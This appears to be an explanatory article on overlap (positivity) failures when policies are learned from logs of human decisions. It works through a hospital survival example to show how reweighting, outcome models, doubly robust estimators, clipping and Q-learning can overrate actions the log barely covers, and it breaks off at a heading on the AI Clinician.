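# Overlap failures when AI policies are trained on logs of human decisions

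## What overlap is and why records of human decisions lack it

Hospitals, courts, lenders and child-welfare agencies record what their staff decided and how each case turned out. Developers can use these records to train an AI policy, a rule that takes the facts of a case and returns an action, without running a new trial. This approach requires overlap, which statisticians also call positivity. For every action the policy may recommend in a case, the records must contain similar cases in which people took that action. Records of human decisions often don't meet this condition. If doctors gave nearly all severely ill patients the same treatment, the records contain almost no evidence about the alternative, and any estimate of how such patients would fare under it depends on a few unusual cases or on extrapolation from other patients.

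### Logs, policies and a running example

A log records a description of each case (X), the action taken (A) and the outcome (Y). Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, call the rule behind the logged actions the behaviour policy. They write it as μ(a|x), the probability that the people in the log take action a in a case of kind x. This probability is the action's propensity. Doctors and judges do not work from written probabilities, so analysts usually have to estimate μ from the log. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), for instance, fits a model of which treatment clinicians pick given a patient's history. The target policy, π(a|x), is the learned or proposed rule whose results the analyst wants to know.

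Each case has one potential outcome for every available action, written Y(a): what would happen if somebody took action a in that case. Only one of them ever enters the log. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, give the example of ambulances fitted out to diagnose and treat strokes on the spot. A patient whom a standard ambulance collected has an observed outcome for standard care and a missing one for the stroke unit. The value of a policy is the average outcome if the policy made all the decisions:

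V(π) = E[Y(Ã)], with the action Ã drawn from π(·|X).

A hypothetical log covers 1,000 patients with a dangerous illness, 600 of them mild cases and 400 severe. Doctors treated half of the mild patients and 396 of the severe ones. Of the treated severe patients, 238 survived, about 60%. Of the 4 untreated severe patients, 3 survived. The true survival rate of untreated severe patients is 30%, but the log doesn't contain that number. In this example, severity is the only thing that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. The propensity of treatment is therefore 0.5 for mild patients and 0.99 for severe ones, and the propensity of leaving a severe patient untreated is 0.01.

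### Overlap in its weak and strict forms

In its weak form, overlap requires that people sometimes took every action the target policy might take, in the same kind of case:

μ(a|x) > 0 whenever π(a|x) > 0, for practically every kind of case x that occurs.

Overlap depends on the target policy as well as on the log. Evaluating a policy that treats every severe patient requires no data on untreated severe patients. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) discusses patients with a penicillin allergy, who almost never receive penicillin. Nobody can learn from hospital records what would happen if all patients, including allergic ones, received the drug. A policy that withholds it from allergic patients avoids this problem, because the paper's definition requires support only for the actions a policy assigns.

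Many statistical guarantees need more than a propensity above zero. With two actions, and e(x) for the propensity of treatment, strict overlap requires a constant η between 0 and 0.5 such that

η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for practically every x.

With more than two actions, the equivalent condition is a minimum probability for each action, which *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) lists among the field's standard assumptions. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain where the constant comes from in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. For a broad class of estimators of an average treatment effect, the lowest achievable variance contains the terms Var(Y(1)|X)/e(X) and Var(Y(0)|X)/(1 − e(X)), and only strict overlap keeps these fractions bounded. Under weak overlap, an infinite log would be enough to find the right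 answer, but a real log may still be far too small.

The running example satisfies the weak form, and even the strict form with η = 0.01, but 1% of 400 patients is only 4 patients. The propensity multiplied by the number of similar cases is what matters in practice.

### Structural and practical violations

A log can have a gap for two reasons. In a structural violation, people could not or would not ever take the action in that kind of case. In a practical violation, they could have taken it, but the log contains few or no examples. Zivich and colleagues define the structural condition by the true propensity in the whole population, Pr(A = a | Z = z) ≥ ε > 0, where Z stands for the recorded features. They define the practical condition by the share observed in a sample, which must also exceed zero. If the true propensity is zero, the observed share must be zero too, but the observed share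 can be zero even when the true propensity is positive.

An empty cell therefore cannot show whether the missing choice was impossible or only rare. Zivich and colleagues give a small table in which all 15 people with a certain pair of features took the action, leaving the cell for going without it empty. They describe two populations that fit the table, one in which going without was impossible and another in which it had a probability of 1%. In the second population, all 15 people in such a group would take the action about 86% of the time, so the table is little evidence for either explanation over the other. Only background knowledge, such as a law or a known contraindication, can determine which is correct.

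The remedy depends on the cause. Xu, Gruber and van der Laan (2026), in *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect*, point out that larger samples can mitigate practical violations but cannot repair structural ones. Even practical violations can persist when the log records a continuous feature such as exact age, because hardly any two patients match. Zivich and colleagues note that more data alone will not fill every cell. Analysts then rely on a statistical model to borrow information from similar cases, so the answer depends on the model. For the table just described, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) gave propensities close to those of a logistic regression when each final branch had to hold at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it could estimate the propensity of going without the action as exactly zero.

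The four untreated severe patients are a practical violation. Doctors can leave such a patient untreated, and four times they did.

### Why people leave narrow records

The law rules out some actions altogether. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) reports that in New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder or for an alleged breach of a domestic-violence protective order may be ineligible for release before trial. Bail records also do not show whether detained defendants would have returned to court freely. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) observes that their appearance in court results from the detention. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in lending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings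 that tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants misstate their accuracy for applicants in general.

A model can still learn from selective labels if judges released some defendants of a given kind and detained others, because the released ones can stand in for the rest. The problem arises where the judges all agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the cases experts find easiest drop out of the labelled data, because every competent expert decides them the same way. Good, consistent decision-makers therefore leave less evidence about the alternatives than erratic ones would.

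The extent of this varies. The same authors studied 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. They modeled the workers' decisions and found only a small number of calls that workers were almost certain to screen out, so little of that log lacked overlap. They then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly screened out a much larger share. A risk model trained only on the investigated calls performed poorly on the calls that workers had screened out, and tests on the investigated calls did not reveal the problem.

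Guidelines constrain decisions much as laws do, but with more exceptions. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, describes American guidance that recommends statins, a class of cholesterol drug, once a patient's estimated cardiovascular risk passes a cutoff such as 10%. If every doctor in a clinic followed the cutoff strictly, its log would contain no untreated patients above 10% and no treated ones below. Software that applies a fixed rule produces the same pattern. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether judges saw a pre-trial risk score, but not the score itself. The score follows mechanically from the defendant's record, so the probability that any case would have received a different recommendation is zero. The trial data therefore lack overlap for the question the researchers wanted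 to ask, despite the randomisation.

Money and logistics also narrow what records contain. Patients who live beyond the range of a mobile stroke unit will probably never appear in its data. American insurers often demand prior authorisation, an approval step before they pay for a drug, and Salzbrenner, Scheier and Qiu (2025), in *Prior Authorization of Medication and Its Influence on Provider Behavior*, report that prescribers have changed what they prescribe to avoid it. In 561 insurers' drug lists, Vu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Authorization, Quantity Limits, and Step Therapy for Patient-Administered Antiemetics*, found prior authorisation or similar restrictions on 39.7% of covered anti-nausea medicines in plans under the Affordable Care Act and 43.4% in Medicaid plans, with wide variation by plan, drug and region.

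Doctors' prescribing habits also reduce overlap. *Personal Formularies of Primary Care Physicians Across 4 Health Care Systems* counted the different drugs that each doctor newly prescribed over two years. The median ranged from 150 at one institution to 296 at another, and individual doctors differed widely, partly because busier doctors see more kinds of problems.

Differences in doctors' habits or insurers' drug lists can help an analyst, because they lead similar patients to receive different drugs. A log pooled across doctors with different habits has more overlap than any one doctor's log. Pooling does not add overlap where every doctor follows the same rule. *POLAR* (2025), a paper on learning treatment sequences from medical records, cites guidelines, physicians' preferences and limited resources as reasons for thin coverage. The gaps that guidelines leave are likely to be harder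 to fill than the others.

### Overlap and confounding

Even a log with plenty of comparisons can give misleading estimates if it omits a confounder, which is a common cause of the action and the outcome. The usual assumption, unconfoundedness, is that the log records every confounder, so that among cases with the same X, the action people took is independent of the potential outcomes. Weisenthal gives the example of a statin study whose records omit patients' socioeconomic status. The estimated effect would be wrong, and no one could detect the error from the data.

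Confounding biases the comparison between treated and untreated patients, whereas missing overlap leaves little data with which to make one. Suppose the doctors in the example had left the four severe patients untreated because they looked sturdy at the bedside, and the log did not record this. Adding a hundred more patients chosen the same way would repeat the bias. In the original example, which has no such confounding, a hundred more untreated severe patients would bring the observed survival rate close to 30%.

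Analysts can partly check overlap in the data, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes, but they cannot check unconfoundedness that way. Even so, they often do not check overlap. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of published studies, found that 68% never mentioned positivity (overlap), while 32% never mentioned the confounding assumption. Studies that used reinforcement learning, which learns policies for sequences of decisions, were generally more likely to omit such assumptions.

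Recording more about each case is the obvious defence against confounding, but it makes overlap worse, as D'Amour and colleagues explain. A richer description is more likely to include a common cause that would otherwise be hidden. It also makes the doctor's decision easier to predict, and a decision that can be predicted perfectly from the record has a propensity of 0 or 1.

If strict overlap holds with constant η, no method of predicting the decision from the recorded features can be right more than 1 − η of the time. A model that predicts doctors' choices with 97% accuracy on the population therefore rules out η = 0.05. Lower accuracy does not show that overlap holds, because accuracy is an average over all patients. In the running example, the best prediction is "treated" for each severe patient and a coin toss for each mild one. It is right for about 696 patients in 1,000, even though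 a severe patient's probability of going untreated is only 0.01.

A second result is that strict overlap becomes more demanding as the log records more features. Suppose doctors treat half of all patients and η = 0.05. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between treated and untreated patients, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, can then be at most about 2.65, however many features the log records. With thousands of features, the average one must therefore add almost nothing to a prediction of the decision once the others are known. Detailed medical records seem unlikely to meet that condition unless doctors base their choices on only a few facts, an exception that D'Amour and colleagues allow for. They also caution against adjusting for features that predict the decision but do not otherwise affect the outcome, because doing so reduces overlap without removing any confounding.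 Telling such features apart from confounders again takes knowledge from outside the log.

### Three ways to score a policy from a log

Off-policy evaluation estimates a target policy's value from data produced by a different policy, called the behaviour policy. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares three estimators that most later methods build on. In the formulas below, n is the number of logged cases and a hat marks an estimated quantity.

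Reweighting uses only outcomes that really occurred. Each logged case receives an importance weight, the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity, and the estimate is the weighted average outcome:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ, where wᵢ = π(Aᵢ|Xᵢ) / μ̂(Aᵢ|Xᵢ).

For a policy that treats all mild patients, each treated mild patient has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and so also represents one untreated patient, whose weight is zero. The estimate is correct on average if the propensities are right and overlap holds. But its variance can be high, because a few cases with small propensities can get weights large enough to dominate the estimate.

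The outcome-model approach, which Dudík and colleagues call the direct method, fits a model m̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome of action a in a case of kind x. It then averages the predictions for the actions the target policy would take:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|Xᵢ) m̂(Xᵢ, a).

The formula does not include propensities, so the estimate is usually much steadier, but any average error in the predictions carries over directly to the estimate. The fitting procedure also does not account for the target policy, so the model may be accurate mainly for actions that people took often and that the policy would not choose. A model's error on case-action pairs that the log hardly contains is called extrapolation error.

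The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors observed in the log:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|Xᵢ) m̂(Xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) ].

The bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average product of the outcome model's error and the relative error of the propensities, so it is zero if either the model or the propensities are correct. Dudík and colleagues tested the outcome model, reweighting and the doubly robust estimator on nine public datasets. The outcome model was badly biased. The other two were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller error. But the researchers had guaranteed overlap by building the logs with uniformly random choices among 4 to 26 options, so no propensity fell below 1/26. Their variance formula for the doubly robust estimator still contains the factor (1 − p)/p, where p is the propensity of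 the action the target policy would take. This factor equals 1 when p is one half and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

For the mild patients, any of the three would work, because there are 300 treated and 300 untreated cases to compare. For the severe patients, every estimate of what happens without treatment must come from the four the doctors left untreated, or from a model's extrapolation from the mild cases. Three of those four lived, compared with about 60% of the treated severe patients, so a policy trained on this log may recommend no treatment for the next severe patient.

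## How missing overlap corrupts value estimates

A policy may recommend no treatment for severe patients for different reasons, depending on how its developers estimate value. If they reweight the logged data, the four untreated patients represent all 400 severe ones. With a fitted outcome model, predictions for untreated severe patients rest on hardly any data, and choosing the action with the highest predicted value then tends to select overestimates.

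### A few cases with very large weights

Under the policy "do not treat severe patients", each of the 396 treated severe patients has an importance weight of zero, because the policy would not have taken the logged action. Each of the four untreated ones has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. Three of them survived, so the estimated survival rate among severe patients is

(100 + 100 + 100 + 0) / 400 = 75%.

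The true rate is 30%. If one more of the four had died, the estimate would have been 50%.

Analysts measure this dependence on a few cases with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted log:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) traces the formula to Kish (1965). For the severe patients, it gives 400² / (4 × 100²) = 4.

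The effective sample size can look better when it is calculated over the whole log. Suppose the policy also treats every mild patient, which gives the 300 treated mild patients a weight of 2 each. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 41,200, so the effective sample size is about 24, or 2.4% of the log. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows the statistician Art Owen's rule of rejecting an estimate when this share falls below 1%. The estimate for this policy would pass, even though four patients carry 40% of the total weight.

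The effective sample size can also rise as the evidence gets worse. If doctors leave 1% of severe patients untreated, a log of 400 severe patients has about a 1.8% chance of containing no untreated ones. The 300 treated mild patients would then be the only cases with any weight, and the effective sample size would rise from 24 to 300. Computing it separately for each kind of case avoids this problem, if the analyst knows which kinds to separate. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) notes that the formula also ignores the outcomes and becomes unreliable when the weights have a very heavy tail.

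The plain reweighted average can also give impossible values, because the number of untreated patients varies by chance. A log of 400 severe patients could well contain seven untreated patients. If five of those seven survived, the estimated survival rate would be 5 × 100/400, or 125%. Many analysts therefore divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. This self-normalised estimate would be 5/7, or 71%, which is possible but still based on only seven people.

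### Weights over a sequence of decisions

Many treatments involve a series of decisions, and the weights then multiply. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the weight of a patient's whole record as

ρ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ),

where sₜ is the patient's condition at step t and aₜ the action taken. If a policy always takes an action with a propensity of 1%, a record that matches it three times in a row has a weight of 100³, or one million. A log would need about a million patients to contain one such record on average.

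Overlap shrinks over long sequences, even when it is good at every decision. Suppose a policy always picks the option that doctors choose 80% of the time. Over 20 decisions, only about 12 records in 1,000 will match the policy throughout (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012), and each has a weight of about 87.

In *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022) encountered this problem in intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their data covered 14,971 patients, with 25 possible treatments at each of up to 20 steps. They considered only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on a validation set. On the 2,995 patients in the final test set, the policies from five learning methods had effective sample sizes between 207 and 437, so most of these patients contributed little to the estimated values.

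### When the propensity is zero

A small propensity makes an estimate noisy, but a propensity of zero biases it, and more data does not reduce the bias. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, derive the bias for the plain reweighted average. Let U(x) be the set of actions that people never take in cases of kind x, and m(x, a) the true average outcome of action a there. Then

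bias = −E[ Σ_{a∈U(X)} π(a|X) m(X, a) ].

The log contains no outcomes for these actions, so they add nothing to the sum. This has the same effect as assigning each one an outcome of zero. Whether zero is good or bad depends on how the analyst codes outcomes.

Suppose the hospital required doctors to treat every severe patient, so the log contained no untreated ones. The table shows the values for severe patients under two codings, when 60% survive with treatment and 30% survive without it.

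| Coding | Treat: true value | Treat: estimate | Do not treat: true value | Do not treat: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival = 1, death = 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Survival = 0, death = −1 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.70 | 0 |

Withholding treatment appears to kill everyone under the first coding and to save everyone under the second. A learner that maximises the estimate would therefore make opposite recommendations from the same records.

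Sachdeva and colleagues saw this effect when they turned CIFAR10, a set of labelled images, into logs of simulated decisions and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero. Plain reweighting produced much less accurate policies when rewards ranged from −1 to 0 than when they ranged from 0 to 1. The researchers also point out that operators tend to avoid actions with poor results. Where that is true, a reward scale that gives missing actions the best possible score favors policies that choose the actions people had reason to avoid.

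The same paper defines support divergence, the share of a policy's decisions that go to actions nobody took in such cases:

D(π|μ) = E[ Σ_{a∈U(X)} π(a|X) ].

Under the hospital's strict rule, a policy that leaves all 400 severe patients untreated has a support divergence of 0.4. An analyst can estimate this from the log by subtracting the average weight from one, because the expected average weight and the support divergence sum to one. If the policy treats all mild patients, the average weight is 300 × 2/1,000 = 0.6, so the estimate is 0.4. The original log has four untreated severe patients, which bring the average weight to 1 and the estimated support divergence to zero, because the measure only detects actions that people never took and misses those they took too rarely.

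Sachdeva and colleagues use support divergence to show how much harm missing actions can do. Let Π be the set of policies from which a learner chooses, including the behaviour policy, and let all outcomes lie between r_min and r_max. Their theorem states that for some pattern of outcomes, the policy with the best reweighted estimate can be worse than the best policy in Π by at least

(r_max − r_min) × max_{π∈Π} D(π|μ),

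even with an infinite log. The proof supposes that every action in the log has the worst outcome and every missing action the best. The estimate gives a policy no credit for missing actions, so the learner stays with what people did and forgoes the gain. This argument requires outcomes of zero or more. If all outcomes are zero or less, the reverse pattern produces the same loss. The learner is then drawn to missing actions that are in fact the worst ones. If zero lies inside the range, the guaranteed loss is smaller.

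In the paper's numerical example, outcomes range from −1 to 0, a good policy has a true value of −0.1, and a bad one has a true value of −0.7. If the bad policy has a support divergence of 0.6, its missing actions could account for −0.6 of its value. The estimate counts those actions as zero, so the bad policy's estimated value is −0.1, the same as the good policy's. With a slightly larger support divergence, the bad policy could have the higher estimate.

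*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) calls an action deficient if it is missing from the log for at least some kinds of case, and new if it is missing for all of them. If doctors never give penicillin to allergic patients, it is deficient but not new, because the log shows how other patients fared on it. A drug approved last month is new. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) observes that existing methods cannot evaluate new actions, because the log holds no information about their rewards.

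### Clipping and its cost

Clipping is a common way to control large weights. The analyst picks a cap M and replaces each weight w with min(M, w). *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes how a smaller cap reduces variance but increases bias.

A cap of 10 reduces the weight of each untreated severe patient from 100 to 10. The random error of the estimate shrinks by a factor of ten, but the estimated survival rate falls from 75% to 3 × 10/400 = 7.5%, because clipping discards nine-tenths of the weight and the plain average counts the discarded part as zero. If the analyst codes death as −1 and survival as 0, the cap changes the estimate from −0.25 to −0.025. The estimated death rate without treatment is then 2.5%, compared with 40% under treatment. Clipping therefore produces a milder form of the bias that comes from a propensity of zero.

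Self-normalising doesn't fix this when a policy covers several kinds of patient. For the policy that treats all mild patients and no severe ones, the mild patients have a total weight of 600 and the severe patients have 40 after clipping. Severe patients therefore make up only about 6% of the clipped average, although they are 40% of the population.

Swaminathan and Joachims show that estimates can go badly wrong when losses, where lower is better, are coded as zero or more. A policy that avoids every action in the log then has an estimated loss of zero, the best possible score, with an estimated variance of zero. They therefore rescale losses to lie between −1 and 0, so that missing weight makes a policy's estimate worse.

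They recommend choosing the cap M on validation data and warn against a very small cap, which would clip every weight and give all policies the same score. They suggest starting with the ratio of the largest propensity to the smallest. Among the severe patients this is 0.99/0.01 = 99, which would lower the weights of 100 only to 99. For these patients, a cap high enough to keep the bias low would leave nearly all the noise in the estimate.

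### How a learner can exploit the weights

The discussion so far assumes a policy fixed in advance. A learning algorithm instead searches many policies for the one with the highest estimated value, and it can raise that estimate by changing which logged cases count toward it.

Suppose the records include enough detail, such as exact age and blood values, to tell individual patients apart. Of the 396 treated severe patients, 158 died. A policy could withhold treatment from anyone who matches one of those 158 and treat everyone else. The 158 then have a weight of zero, because doctors treated them and the policy would not. The four untreated patients also have a weight of zero, because the policy would treat them. Only the 238 treated survivors remain, so the self-normalised estimate is 100% survival, with an effective sample size of 238. Yet the policy is not based on any evidence about what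 would have saved the 158, and it would withhold treatment from new patients who resemble them.

Researchers call this propensity overfitting. Liu and colleagues explain it as a shift in the population. Because a policy can change which action a patient receives but not which patients arrive, the weights should average one within each kind of case. The usual objective does not enforce this, so the learner can reduce the weight of patients who would fare badly under any action.

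One example has many possible actions. In half of the cases, one action earns 1 and the rest earn 0. In the other half, half of the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best policy averages zero. If the log is small and contains only one positive reward, a learner can reach an estimated value of 1 by picking unlogged actions in all the other cases. The resulting policy may choose an action that earns −5 in cases where the best available reward is −1.

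A policy can more easily keep bad outcomes out of its value estimate when it makes a sequence of decisions. In another of their examples, a risky operation succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a long series of further procedures that always end badly. If the series is long enough, some combination of later procedures will be missing from the log. If a policy chooses the operation followed by that combination, all the logged bad endings get a weight of zero, and the estimate counts only the successes.

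The usual safeguards help less than one might expect:

- **Separate validation data.** If the policy avoids a kind of patient with poor outcomes, the same kind of patient also drops out of the validation estimate.
- **Shifting rewards to be non-negative.** This removes the benefit of avoidance for the plain average. It has no effect on the self-normalised one, because adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every policy's estimate.
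- **Checking the variance or the effective sample size.** A policy can avoid a small group of patients without changing either figure much.

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) reports a related problem with self-normalised estimates. As a policy moves beyond the edge of the logged data, the sum of the weights in the denominator shrinks and the estimate rises.

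Liu and colleagues measured the effect in a simulator of brain-tumour growth, with 30 monthly decisions on whether to give chemotherapy. They scaled values so that random treatment scored 0 and the best policy found by direct trial in the simulator scored 100. One method combined clipped, self-normalised weights with a penalty on variance. In a version of the simulator where the recorded features fully described the patient's state, its policies had an average true value of 63, but the validation estimate was about 31 points too high. The standard error was 13 points over five runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Allowing only actions logged for similar patients reduced the overestimate to about 5 points.

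### Choosing the highest estimate

Developers who fit an outcome model avoid large weights, but selecting the action with the highest estimate favors actions whose value the model has overestimated. This happens even if the estimates are right on average.

The four untreated patients show how this works without any flaw in the method. If each has a 30% chance of survival, the chance that at least three survive is

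4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ ≈ 8.4%.

Among many such groups, about 8 in 100 would show higher survival without treatment than the 60% with treatment. In those groups, observed survival without treatment would average about 77%, although the true rate is 30%. In the other 92 or so, the estimate would often be too low, but underestimates would do no harm because the policy would recommend treatment anyway.

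A mistake becomes more likely as the number of rarely tried options grows. Suppose doctors had tried ten unusual treatments, each with a true survival rate of 30%, on four severely ill patients each. The chance that at least one treatment would show 75% survival or more is about 58%. More data on each option makes a mistake less likely. With 40 untreated patients instead of four, the chance that their observed survival would exceed 60% is below 1 in 10,000.

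A model can also be systematically wrong. Suppose mild patients survive equally often with and without treatment, and the developers fit a model that assumes treatment has the same effect at every level of severity. The 600 mild patients determine nearly all of the estimated effect, which is close to zero. The model then predicts about 60% survival for severe patients, whether or not they are treated. Its fit to the log would look good because only four of the 1,000 cases could contradict it.

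*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) traces extrapolation error to three related causes. The log may contain no examples of an action in a given situation. It may contain so few that their results misrepresent what usually happens, as with the four patients. Or the fitting procedure may weight common actions so heavily that the model is inaccurate for the actions the new policy chooses, even when the log has examples of them.

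### How Q-learning copies an inflated value

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy for sequences of decisions from a fixed log. Many of its methods estimate an action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a). This is the expected total outcome after taking action a in situation s and following a stated policy from then on. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates these values for the best policy. For each logged step, it takes the situation s, the action a, the immediate reward r and the next situation s′, and updates

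Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) ].

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old value, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The situation s, the action a and the reward all come from the log, but the maximum is taken over every action available in the next situation, including those that nobody took there.

Suppose doctors first saw the 400 severe patients a day earlier, when they could either operate or wait. They waited, and the patients became severe. Several hundred similar patients had the operation, and 65% of them survived. Survival is the only reward and γ is 1. The error then spreads as follows:

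1. In the severe state, the estimates are 0.60 for treatment and 0.75 for no treatment. The true value of no treatment is 0.30.
2. The update for waiting uses the larger estimate, so the value of waiting approaches 0.75. Its true value is 0.60, which a patient gets by waiting and then having treatment.
3. On the first day, waiting now looks better than operating, at 0.75 against 0.65, so the policy recommends waiting.
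4. Any earlier decision that leads to this first day, such as a referral to the hospital, also takes on the value 0.75.

Patients who followed the policy would wait, go untreated and survive 30% of the time instead of 65%. The log has plenty of data on both first-day choices, and about 60% of the patients whose doctors waited survived. But Q-learning calculates the value of waiting from its own estimate for the next day, which four patients determine, instead of averaging the outcomes of everyone who waited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two steps in general terms. The maximum selects an optimistic error, and the update spreads it to other estimates.

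Neural networks can make this worse because they use the same parameters to estimate many values. An update that raises the value of waiting may also raise the value of leaving a severe patient untreated, which in turn raises the next target for waiting. If the log has no cases of severe patients left untreated, no data corrects that value, and the estimates can grow without limit. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning algorithms are not generally guaranteed to converge except in problems small enough to store every value in a table.

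A system that learns only from a fixed log cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that a system that can run new trials will try an action it overrates, observe the poor result and lower the estimate. Overestimates can even be useful in that setting, because they encourage exploration.

The error can occur even when the log contains only good decisions. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two situations and two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1 in the first situation, and every other combination earns nothing. The log contains only the best behaviour, which is to take the first action in the first situation and the second action in the second. A learning method that estimates values from similar cases has one example of each action, so it gives each action the same value in both situations. The first action gets the higher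 value, so the learned policy always chooses it, even in the second situation, where it earns nothing and never appears in the log.

### Experiments on fixed data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters for neural networks. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward, and DDPG, then a leading algorithm for tasks with continuous actions. One DDPG agent controlled the robot and collected data. A second agent learned from the data without ever controlling the robot. They compared three kinds of data, with five random seeds for each:

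- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions. The second then learned from everything the first had recorded.
- **Concurrent.** Both agents learned at the same time from the same growing set of records, although only the first chose the actions.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent recorded a million steps of expert behaviour, and the second agent learned from those.

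The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments. In the imitation experiment, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn, even though every example came from an expert. In the final-buffer experiment, its estimates were still unstable, even though the dataset was large and varied.

The concurrent experiment gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Both agents used the same algorithm and the same records, but the second agent did worse in every run, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Neither the quality nor the amount of data can explain this difference. The first agent's choices were producing the data, so the data could show when it had overrated an action.

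A further test on two much simpler tasks, balancing a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, supports this explanation. DDPG learned both tasks from fixed logs of only 5,000 steps of entirely random actions. The logs were enough because, in such small environments, random actions covered most of what the agent could do.

The failure also occurs when the set of possible actions is limited. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained several algorithms on fixed records of Atari games, each produced by a single behaviour policy. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that generated the records, and the strongest performers also had stable value estimates. In both papers, a method that keeps the learner close to the logged actions did better.

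These experiments tested older algorithms without safeguards, and later methods usually have some. But *SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in value estimation as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes overestimation to errors that build up through repeated updates, and finds that unfamiliar actions are more likely to introduce these errors.

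### Why a doubly robust estimate does not fix the problem

Because the doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two parts to be correct, it might seem to offer protection when the other is weak. But an action that nobody took has no logged outcomes, so the correction term never applies to it, and the estimate for that action is simply the model's prediction. Sachdeva and colleagues show this by splitting the formula into supported and unsupported actions. With correct propensities, the remaining bias is

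E[ Σ_{a∈U(X)} π(a|X) ( m̂(X, a) − m(X, a) ) ],

the model's error on the missing actions, weighted by how often the policy would choose them. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, gives the same account of the bias. Knowing that the propensity is exactly zero does not help, because it supplies no outcome with which to check the model.

If the hospital had treated every severe patient, the model that assumes a constant treatment effect would predict about 60% survival without treatment. The doubly robust estimate would also be about 60%, twice the true rate. In their image experiments, Sachdeva and colleagues made the outcome model less accurate by removing input features. As the model's accuracy fell, the policies learned with the doubly robust estimator became worse.

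With four untreated patients the correction does apply, but it brings back their noise. Starting from a prediction of 0.60, the three survivors each have an error of 0.40 and the patient who died has an error of −0.60. The estimate becomes

0.60 + (100/400) × (3 × 0.40 − 0.60) = 0.75.

A perfect model would not change the result. If the model predicts the true rate of 0.30, the estimate is 0.30 + (100/400) × (3 × 0.70 − 0.30), which is again 0.75. The weights of the four patients add up to 400, so the correction cancels the model's prediction and leaves their observed survival rate. The estimator would be right on average over many logs, but a hospital has only one log. Riachi and colleagues note more generally that the performance of a doubly robust estimate also depends on the effective sample size.

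Poor overlap can also make the confidence intervals around a value estimate misleading. In *Adaptive Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Mean Potential Outcome*, Xu and van der Laan (2026) estimated the value of fixed treatment rules on 500 simulated datasets for each of several settings. With poor overlap and 500 cases per dataset, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 86% of the time for a standard doubly robust estimator and 75% for reweighting alone, even after the researchers raised the smallest estimated propensities to a minimum level. With good overlap, the figures were about 96% and 97%. Doubling the number of cases in the poor-overlap setting raised coverage to about 91% for the doubly robust estimator and 82% for reweighting.

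## What unsupported recommendations looked like in hospital data

Much of the evidence about unsupported recommendations in practice comes from intensive care, where several research groups have trained policies on the same public database and checked one another's work. Most of these policies are for treating sepsis, which can cause dangerous drops in blood pressure. Doctors treat these drops with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give.

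### The AI Clinician

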